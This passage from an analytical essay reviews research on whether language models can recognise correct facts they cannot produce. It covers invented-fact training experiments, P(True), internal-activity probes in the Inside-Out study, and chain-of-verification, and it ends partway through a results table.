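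Zhao and colleagues also use information theory to argue that further processing by a model with fixed weights adds no information about an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. Checking could still help the model make better use of the information already in its weights.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight assistant model from Google. The model answered each question, judged whether its answer was right, and then answered again. At each step it gave its most probable output, so random variation could not explain any change of answer.

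Gemma's accuracy at the first attempt was 75.5%. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Discarding the answers it rejected would leave about 91% of the questions answered, and about 82% of those answers would be right. This is a verifier gain of roughly 6 points by the pooled measure of Lu and colleagues.

The answers improved less, with accuracy rising 3.7 points to 79.2% at the second attempt. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but it also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Because it had accepted so many wrong answers, that 27% made up more than a third of all the wrong answers it changed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from asking again rather than from the check.

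The result still differs from the near-zero gaps of the earlier experiments, and several things could explain this. Gemma is a newer model with further training, and TriviaQA is a different set of questions. The method also let Gemma produce a new answer, whereas a filter can only select from answers a model has already given.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's verdicts depended on more than the probability of its answers. Among wrong answers, the probability Gemma had assigned to an answer did not help predict whether it would later reject that answer, but the confidence it had stated in words before the check was a moderately good predictor. The judge in the Is-It-Valid proof can use only the answer's probability, so it could not behave this way. A prompted check can evidently draw on information that the model did not fully use when choosing its answer, although Gemma still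 approved two thirds of its mistakes.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, found that the value of such verdicts depends heavily on the model and the questions. On multiple-choice science questions, a 7B Qwen model's verdicts separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than a standard measure based on the probability of each answer. The advantage was far smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and for some other models the verdicts were worse than the probabilities. A model that has learned a popular misconception may well rely on it again when checking its answer.

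Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably when Kumaran and colleagues gave it wrong answers from elsewhere instead of its own, even when those answers were highly plausible. It had almost no trouble with unrelated ones. Its own mistakes are harder to catch because they are the answers it already gave the highest probability. Davidson and colleagues, who supplied the candidate answers themselves and taught their models invented facts, did find a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to each fact.

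## Invented facts: recognising an answer before being able to give it

Outsiders rarely know how often a particular fact appeared in a model's training data, so experiments on real facts cannot easily show how much exposure a model needs to recognise an answer or to give it. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. No model had been trained on these facts before the experiment, so the researchers could control how often they appeared in each model's training.

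### A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari

The researchers had commercial models invent 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias) and write ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They then fine-tuned (further trained) eight open-weight models on these 1,500 sentences. The eight were a small model, with 3 to 4 billion weights, and a larger one, with 11 to 14 billion, from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families.

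The training text contained only statements, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and none of the test questions. In the generation test a model had to name the cure, and in the verification test it had to accept the true candidate and reject false ones. Davidson and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true candidates accepted and the share of false candidates rejected, so always answering yes scores 50%. They asked both whether a candidate was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a bias towards replying "True" would not help. The models reasoned in writing before each answer.

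In all eight models, verification developed before generation. After a few passes through the sentences, a model could score well above 50% on verification while naming almost none of the answers. With more passes, both scores rose and the gap between them usually closed, sooner in larger models. The smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended. Developers usually watch the training loss, a measure of prediction error, but they could not have spotted the gap from it because the loss can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

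A model that recognises Hoibalbali as the answer before it can give the name cannot be checking in the way Zhou and colleagues saw on reasoning problems, where a verifier produces its own answer first and then compares it with the candidate. The name in the question must help the model use an association that the open question does not bring out.

It is harder to say how precise that association was, because the false candidates were easy to reject. Those described in the paper's appendix pair an invented answer with a real subject, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because it is unclear whether an imaginary drug also cures other imaginary diseases. A model can reject the malaria claim if it has learned which drugs treat malaria, or only that Hoibalbali goes with made-up diseases. To name the cure, it has to pick out Hoibalbali from every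 other name.

The models rejected these false candidates about as often throughout training, so balanced accuracy rose mainly because they accepted more true ones. They had learned something, since they accepted Hoibalbali for the right disease and still rejected it for malaria. But they may have learned as little as the model that retains only the month of a birthday. In a harder test, the false candidate would be a second invented drug from the same training text.

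### What survives further training

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented answers. Their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. New training can therefore reopen the gap between verifying and producing an answer after it has closed.

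Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a similar split when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on medical exam questions. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. But its scores on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose slightly, from 71.54% to 72.20% in medical subjects and from 64.82% to 65.51% in the others.

TriviaQA and MMLU cover different material, so these scores cannot show that the model still recognised the facts it no longer produced. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the model on a set of TriviaQA questions in both open and multiple-choice form. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on the open versions but barely changed on the multiple-choice versions.

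But most of that fall had little to do with memory. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly after it. In 77.3% of them, the answer was marked wrong because of its format or length, since the marking scheme required an exact match. With four examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for this kind of mistake, so the two formats tested different skills as well as different kinds of remembering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy alone cannot show whether a fact is missing from a model's weights or is stored there but not recalled.

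Wordy answers are a less likely explanation for the collapse that Davidson and colleagues saw. Their main marking program checked only whether the right name appeared anywhere in the final answer, and a second model's marks agreed closely with the program's.

People also usually recognise more than they can recall. In *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect*, participants given a recognition test identified an average of 6.50 studied words, while those asked to recall the words unaided produced 1.16. But Tulving and Thomson (1973) found that people who had studied pairs such as "glue" and "chair" sometimes failed to recognise "chair" on its own, yet recalled it when given "glue". The usual explanation is encoding specificity, which *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* describes as the principle that a cue helps only to the extent that it matches what the person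 stored. Later experiments found the same reversal for common surnames such as Cooper, but almost none for distinctive ones such as Kierkegaard. So even in people, recognition's advantage depends on the cues and the material.

### Accepting the old answer and the new one

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the original answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. When asked the open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. When asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer had become false.

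Accepting both answers is not always a mistake. A disease can have two cures, and the training sentence about Hoibalbali describes it only as "a cure". Even when only one answer can be right at a time, the old one may once have been right. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model should retain both the old fact and the new one after an update, and give the new one when asked for the latest information. A question that mentions no date does not test whether the model can do this.

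The weekly Billboard chart of popular songs is a cleaner test because only one song holds each position in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the flagship models of OpenAI and Google at the time, whether a particular song held a particular position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect was largest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks.

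Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the multi-verse state. If outdated answers were lingering after an update, songs from earlier weeks should cause more trouble than songs from later ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, both caused about the same amount of trouble, which looks more like ordinary confusion between neighbouring weeks. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks, which fits their interpretation better.

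Real updates also don't always change a model's own answers as cleanly as in the experiment. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that models kept giving superseded medical guidance and sometimes mixed old and new advice. Outdated content persisted more often after some kinds of revision than others. A change to the strength of a recommendation, or to the patients it covers, may be harder for a model to learn than entirely new guidance.

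### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The developers of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 do not reveal how often particular facts appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used media coverage as a proxy and chose three subjects that receive different amounts of it: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The questions covered 2002 to 2024. For each fact, a model had to produce the value, accept the true value and reject an altered one.

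The results fell into three regimes. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify facts that they could not produce, and with still more, they could do both. Recent events tended to be closer to the third regime than old ones, and share prices closer than basketball scores. Lottery numbers did not fully reach the third regime in any year.

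*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar progression for recall alone. Across 38 models, the quality of recalled scholarly references rose with model size and topic frequency along an S-shaped curve. At the low end models made references up, then quality climbed and levelled off. Davidson and colleagues add the claim that verification has its own curve, which rises earlier than the one for recall.

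Their overall scores support that claim less than they seem to. GPT 5.4 produced the right value 45% of the time and judged 73% of candidates correctly, a raw gap of 28 points. But random guessing on a yes/no question is right half the time. Suppose GPT 5.4 fully knew the 45% of facts it could produce and guessed at random on the rest. It would then judge 45% plus half of the remaining 55% correctly, or 72.5%. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, using their averages over the three subjects.

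| Model | Values produced correctly | Candidates judged correctly | Expected from knowing those values and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Five of the six models had verification scores within two points of what guessing would produce. The sixth, GPT 5.4 nano, did worse than a coin flip. It also refused most of the open questions on the less-covered subjects but never refused to judge a candidate answer, so part of its raw gap comes from the difference in refusals.

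Averages over three subjects and 23 years can still hide a real gap in the middle regime. Guessing cannot explain the results on invented facts, where models verified answers with well over 50% accuracy but could produce almost none of them. The training experiments are therefore stronger evidence that verification develops first than the tests on commercial models, which mainly suggest that the same may happen with real facts.

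### A dispute about a basketball score

The clearest case of a gap between recognising and recalling facts in a commercial model comes from basketball. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people disagreeing about the final score of a game in 2013. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Its average accuracy at judging scores was therefore 84%, whereas a model that knew half the scores and guessed on the rest would average 75%.

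If they ask the model about each score separately, there are four possible outcomes:

| Verdict on Alice's score (true) | Verdict on Bob's score (false) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts | Accepts | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Alice wins outright about 70% of the time and Bob 2.4%. In the remaining 27%, the verdicts do not settle the dispute.

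Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two verdicts are independent, meaning that accepting Alice's score doesn't change how likely the model is to accept Bob's. This may well be false, since both questions concern the same game. A model that remembers the game would judge both scores correctly, while one that doesn't might accept any score it sees. Without the assumption, Alice's chance of winning outright could be anywhere from 68% to 80%, and Bob's from 0% to 12%. Alice stays ahead throughout these ranges, but the 2.4% figure for Bob depends on independence.

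Asking directly for the score is more informative than the coin flip Davidson and colleagues compare it to. A basketball game has hundreds of plausible final scores, so a model that names the exact one half the time remembers a lot. When it is wrong, it will usually name a third score rather than Bob's. Having the model check both scores raises Alice's chance of clear support from 50% to about 70%.

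Some of that benefit may come from partial knowledge. The researchers made false basketball scores by changing the true ones by one to ten points, which can turn a win into a loss. A model that remembers only who won can then reject the false score without knowing the true one.

If Alice and Bob consult different models, they may get different verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than GPT 5.4 overall, but when the two disagreed about whether a true statement was correct, GPT 5.4 was right 32.2% of the time. Even when the models agree, both can be wrong. On share prices, they accepted the same false value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

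### A leaning towards yes

Averaged over the three subjects, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true statements but also 36% of false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no bias toward accepting statements, but the two smaller Gemini models did. Their developer had trained them partly to imitate a larger model, a process called distillation. Davidson and colleagues found that distillation preserved the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones.

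More reasoning made the bias worse in the GPT models. At medium reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true candidates, up from 71% at low effort, but it also accepted 57% of false ones, up from 46%. The ability to produce the right value hardly changed in any of the six models.

Some of the written reasoning shows how a model can judge a claim without knowing the fact. When asked about lottery numbers from August 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that it had no database to consult, but accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in prompts of this kind often match the data they come from. In another case, it suspected that someone had made up the numbers to test it. Both arguments are about the likely purpose of the question and give no evidence about the draw.

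How useful a biased verifier is depends on what share of the candidates it checks are false. At GPT 5.4's average error rates, its verdicts are more accurate than always answering yes or always answering no only if between about 22% and 69% of the candidates are false. If users are right 90% of the time, GPT 5.4's verdicts would be right only 80% of the time, so accepting every candidate would be more accurate.

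Some models lean towards "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts. In English, all five chose the second of two options more often when he rephrased the choice as a yes/no question in which "no" stood for that option. Four of them also leaned towards "no" when he asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement, so they seemed to favour the word itself. If an experiment uses only true candidates, or only one phrasing, researchers can easily mistake such a habit for knowledge or ignorance.

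In ordinary conversation, a model may not check a claim at all. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages, either asking directly whether a statement was true or mentioning it in a request for study materials or academic papers. Most of the models challenged the statement less often when it was mentioned in a request. Across all such requests, the models pushed back 65.3% of the time, often indirectly. A high verification score therefore does not mean that a model will correct a user who hasn't asked it to verify anything.

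### How close the wrong answers are

How often a model picks the true answer can depend on which false ones it is offered. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study of facts in English and Persian, tested small models on 500 facts, each with one true completion and four false ones. A model trained on English and tested in English chose correctly 68.8% of the time when the false completions were random answers to the same type of question, and 55.2% when they were close alternatives, such as a country's largest non-capital city in place of its capital.

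The choice of false candidates can reverse a conclusion. Oji and colleagues continued the English model's training on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence mentioning the subjects of the 500 facts. They then took the facts the model got right in English and checked how many it also got right in Persian. With random alternatives, the model seemed to carry over facts about Persian subjects better than facts about world-famous ones (55.2% against 48.7%). With close alternatives, it did worse on the Persian subjects (25.0% against 41.5%). A Persian name is a good reason to choose an Iranian city over Paris or Tokyo, but it does not help when every option is an Iranian city.

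Davidson and colleagues altered share prices by no more than 2%, and in the lottery questions they changed two of the five winning numbers. These false answers are harder to reject than the malaria claim, but the researchers still chose them without regard to what the model itself was likely to say.

### Why filtering can still fail

Davidson and colleagues define the gap in two ways. In the user's view, which they tested, someone else proposes the candidate answer. They measure how well the model judges these candidates, subtract the best score it could get by always giving the same verdict, and compare the result with how often the model produces the right answer. In the self-improvement view, the model judges its own answers, so the share of false candidates is its error rate. The gain is the share of its answers that it judges correctly minus the share that are correct.

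This second measure can be large even when a model's answers do not improve. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly and then rejects every answer. Its judgments are right 90% of the time, and the measure subtracts the 10% it would score by accepting every answer, so its gain is 80 points. The measure subtracts nothing for always rejecting answers, which may score far higher than always accepting them.

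They did not test best-of-N selection, in which a model gives many answers to one question and keeps the one it rates highest. This is close to the filtering that produced almost no gain on the Natural Questions trivia. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts had already reached the third regime, where a model can both produce and verify the answers. That cannot be true of most of them, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. Their explanation could still hold if the model had learned nearly every fact either well or hardly at all.

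Another explanation is that the false candidates come from different sources. A model only has to detect a poor match to reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, but when it filters its own answers, it has to reject the mistakes it is most likely to make.

Filtering also requires at least one right answer among the attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer each time it tries, there is only a 12% chance that the answer appears in 128 independent attempts. For an invented name that the model has barely learned, the chance could be much smaller. The gap that Davidson and colleagues found was most striking when generation accuracy was near zero, which is when the attempts are least likely to include a right answer. A user who asks whether Hoibalbali is the cure supplies the name that the model could not. Without that question, the model would have to make many more attempts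 before it could recognise the right answer among them.

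## Ranking right answers a model rarely gives: the Inside-Out study

Generation and verification are easier to compare when both use the same list of candidate answers. For each candidate, researchers can compute how likely the model is to produce it and how likely it is to judge it correct, then check which number better ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), the standard measure of how likely a model is to judge an answer correct, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They repeat the question in a prompt, add a proposed answer, and ask the model whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A.

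Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model's P(True) was well calibrated for answers written by people, but its own answers were harder to judge. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

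Even so, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that verification improves faster than generation. As with verifier gain, part of the difference may come from discarding questions the model could not answer.

Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped further, especially on tasks with short answers, such as trivia. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The list shows the model rival answers and which answer it gives most often, so this check combines verification with a test of consistency.

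P(True) depends on how researchers compute it. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a published version that asks the model to answer A or B but then measures the probability that its reply starts with "True". For one Qwen3 model, this score ranked right answers to multiple-choice exam questions below wrong ones. Supplying the opening words of the reply and then comparing the probabilities of A and B gave the Qwen3 models an average AUROC of 0.632. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

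### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one. The measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. The paper defines full knowledge of the fact as a K of 1. K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question.

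The same model can have a different K for each way of scoring answers. Gekhman and colleagues used three scores based on the model's output probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces; that probability adjusted for the answer's length; and P(True). They compared these with a score based on the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. To get this score, they trained a simple classifier, often called a probe, that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate whether an answer is right. They say the model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the outputs.

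One question in the study asks which company produced the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
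| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

P(True) ranks the answers better than the probability of producing them does, mostly because it moves Volvo Buses from the bottom to a tie for the top. But it would be of little use as a yes/no check, since it also gives BMW more than 90%. The classifier puts both right answers at the top, although it scores neither above 50%.

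### Twelve comparisons

The full experiment used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all further trained as assistants. Each answered about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. The researchers chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For every question, they collected the model's default answer, built by taking the most probable word piece at each step, and 1,000 more answers generated with some randomness. A separate model marked the answers. The reference answer was missing for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it to those lists.

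P(True) ranked the answers better than either version of the answer's probability did, for all three models on all four relations. This is direct evidence that verification and generation do not use stored knowledge in the same way. The models could judge some answers to be right even though they were unlikely to give them.

The way Gekhman and colleagues built the lists makes the size of that advantage harder to interpret. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right, so the list held the wrong answers the model was most likely to give, plus a right answer it had never given. The probability of producing an answer will almost certainly rank that right answer low, while random scores would, on average, rank it above half of the wrong ones. Some of P(True)'s lead could therefore come from being less closely tied to the model's most likely mistakes, even if it carries little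 more information about which answers are right. With randomly chosen wrong answers, as in the Is-It-Valid proof, the probability of producing an answer would perform much better.

The classifier did better still, with a higher K than P(True) in all 12 comparisons. Its average advantage was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral. It was small for Llama because P(True) already ranked Llama's answers well.

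### Right answers that never come up

On 7% to 9% of the questions, depending on the criteria, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Chance cannot explain this. On the spouse questions, the study's counts work out to more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would put a single right answer first less than 1% of the time.

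Such answers limit what a model can gain by generating many candidates and choosing the best. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with each way of choosing.

| Answer chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common of the 1,000 | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable of the 1,000 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
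| Classifier's top choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Classifier's top choice, with the right answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| A right answer whenever there is one among the 1,000 | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing with the classifier raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over the default answer. This gain is larger than Song and colleagues usually got by filtering trivia answers, but the method required 1,000 attempts per question and a classifier trained on marked answers. Gekhman and colleagues do not report the accuracy from choosing with P(True), so the experiment does not show whether asking the model to judge its own answers would have helped.

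Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by the study's measure but gained the least from the classifier, only 1 point. Llama had the least hidden knowledge and gained 3.3 points. K counts every pair of answers ranked in the right order, including pairs far down the list, but only the top answer matters when a system has to choose one.

Adding the missing right answers raised the average to 32%, but a system that does not know the answer cannot add it.

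Letting a model reason before it answers is one way to reach such facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. In some cases, the share of questions with a right answer nearly doubled. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and needed little working out.

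Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long. The content of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers took the related facts the model had mentioned, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. Related facts can apparently serve as cues, but reasoning that contained false ones was more likely to end in a false answer.

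### What the classifier could have learned

A classifier trained on right and wrong answers might learn facts from its training data, and the knowledge would then come from the classifier rather than the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data, along with reversed versions, where the person named in one spouse question is the answer to another. Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions hardly changed the results. The classifier is also a weighted sum, which has no obvious way to store the marriages of people who never appeared in its training data.

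The classifier could still learn what a right answer tends to look like. Every right answer in its training data matched the wording of the reference answer, while the model generated the wrong answers with a lot of randomness. If the classifier learned to prefer tidy, official names, it might favour "Volvo Buses" for that reason alone. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model lacks a fact, the internal signals that predict whether its answer is true come mainly from the text of the answer.

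Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied language models writing conclusions to logical arguments. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as classifiers trained on internal activity. The language models often failed by writing fragments, which is less of a problem with short names. Still, *Inside-Out* doesn't include a test like this, and adding one would be useful.

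The comparison with P(True) was also uneven. The classifier learned from marked answers to 2,000 questions, whereas P(True) came from one fixed prompt with no examples. Gekhman and colleagues did not test the prompt that shows a model five of its own answers, although it also produces a score from the model's outputs. Their definition requires hidden knowledge to exceed what any such score can reveal, but the 40% advantage is only over the three scores they tested.

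Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is present in a model's output probabilities. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. The difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a classifier. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8B model, the classifier was only slightly better than the score difference, with an AUROC of 0.989 against 0.980.

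A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. The cut-off may matter more in studies that count yes/no verdicts, because a model that leans towards "yes", as GPT 5.4 did, may rank candidates better than its verdicts suggest.

### Recall or truth?

Another objection is that internal activity may show how a model arrived at an answer rather than whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by having them complete about 12,000 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. For someone it has no information about, it might name a city that its training text doesn't link to that person.

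To tell these mistakes apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output probabilities a lot, the mistake depended on something the model associated with the subject. About 16% of Llama's mistakes were of this kind, and they were most common for well-known subjects.

| Llama's answers | AUROC of the best classifier | AUROC of the answer's probability |
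|---|---|---|
| Right answers against mistakes with no strong link to the subject | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Right answers against mistakes based on an association | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The classifier could easily detect when Llama was guessing. It was much worse at detecting a false association, and the answer's probability did not help. The model with the mistaken birthday has this kind of false association.

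If most of the right answers in the training data come from questions a model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions it does not, a classifier may learn only to tell the two kinds of question apart. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on questions the model had answered correctly by default, and took the wrong answers from the same questions. K also compares answers within a question, so a classifier cannot score well just by detecting that the model is guessing. But it could still score well by measuring how strongly each candidate is linked to the subject, and that would fail for Obama and Chicago. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier ranked BMW low for the Volvo B58, which is encouraging, but they did not measure K separately for mistakes of this kind.

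Some of the information does seem to be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Classifiers that used another model's internal activity often did just as well, because models tend to fail on the same questions. When one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity gave better predictions on factual questions, but not in mathematics. This supports the idea that a model's internal activity contains information about whether it will recall a fact correctly, though predicting success is a different task from identifying the right answer.

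In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and then judge their own answers. Lu fitted a score to separate right from wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the score ranked wrong answers that the model had confidently accepted above right answers it had confidently rejected. The score therefore tracked the model's opinion of its answer when applied to a new subject.

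The classifier in *Inside-Out* outperformed P(True), so it must have used more than that opinion. But Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested it on the same four relations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some internal signals of truth that apply to many subjects and others that apply to only one. If the extra information is the narrow kind, developers would need a new set of labeled answers for each kind of fact they wanted to check.

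## Asking about one claim at a time: chain-of-verification

Most people who use a language model cannot inspect its internal activity, but they can ask it another question. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions about the claims in it, and answer those questions. In most versions of the method, the model answered the questions without seeing the draft. The researchers hoped that, when asked a short question, the model would correctly recall facts it had got wrong in a longer answer.

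### Four steps, four versions

The model first drafts an answer. Given the original question and this draft, it then writes questions that test the draft's claims. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, it might ask when the war started and ended. It answers these questions and uses the answers to rewrite the draft. The same model does every step, guided by a few worked examples in each prompt, although the last prompt describes the answers as coming "from another source". VeriFY, a later method, trains a model to check itself rather than relying on prompts.

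There are four versions of the method, which differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers its questions:

- In the *joint* version, it writes the questions and answers them in one prompt, with the draft in view.
- In the *two-step* version, it answers all the questions together in a second prompt that leaves out the draft.
- In the *factored* version, each question has its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
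- The *factor-and-revise* version adds a comparison to the factored one. Before rewriting, the model labels each claim as consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent with the answer to its question.

The comparison can wrongly find an inconsistency when the draft and the answer are both right. In the paper's example, a draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836, which Dhuliawala and colleagues say should count as an inconsistency. But both dates are correct, because Texas was an independent republic in between. A badly chosen question can therefore lead the model to remove a true claim.

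The main experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta base model from early 2023 that is far behind current models. Its scores are out of date, but the comparisons between versions of the method still show what each part contributes.

### From 17% to 70%

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested Llama 65B with 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", varying the profession and city. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct. When the model answered a separate question about each name, about 70% of its answers were right. The researchers conclude that a model can often tell that a claim is false when asked about it alone.

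The rise from 17% to 70% cannot be credited to isolation alone, because the direction and difficulty of the questions change too. In the paper's main illustration, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton when asked to name politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born. The second question isolates her from the rest of the list, but it also gives a person and asks for a place, while the first gives a place and asks for people. Language models often recall a fact in one direction and not in the other. The second question is also easier because the model only has to recall one detail about a person it has already named, rather than search for people who meet two conditions.

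The 70% includes questions about names that belonged on the list, so it is not the share of errors the model caught. If there was one question per name, the model must have answered correctly for between 64% and 84% of the wrong names, depending on how well it did on the right ones. A wrong answer can also expose an error. If the model had wrongly said that Clinton was born in Houston, it would still have had a reason to remove her from a list of people born in New York. But a birthplace question cannot show that someone on a list of politicians is actually a singer.

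### Isolated questions and open questions

A second test gives a cleaner comparison. It used 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films", and measured precision, the share of listed items that were correct. The researchers varied the type of verification question and whether the model saw its draft while answering it. Without verification, precision was 0.12.

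| Checking questions | Draft in view (joint) | Each question alone (factored) |
|---|---|---|
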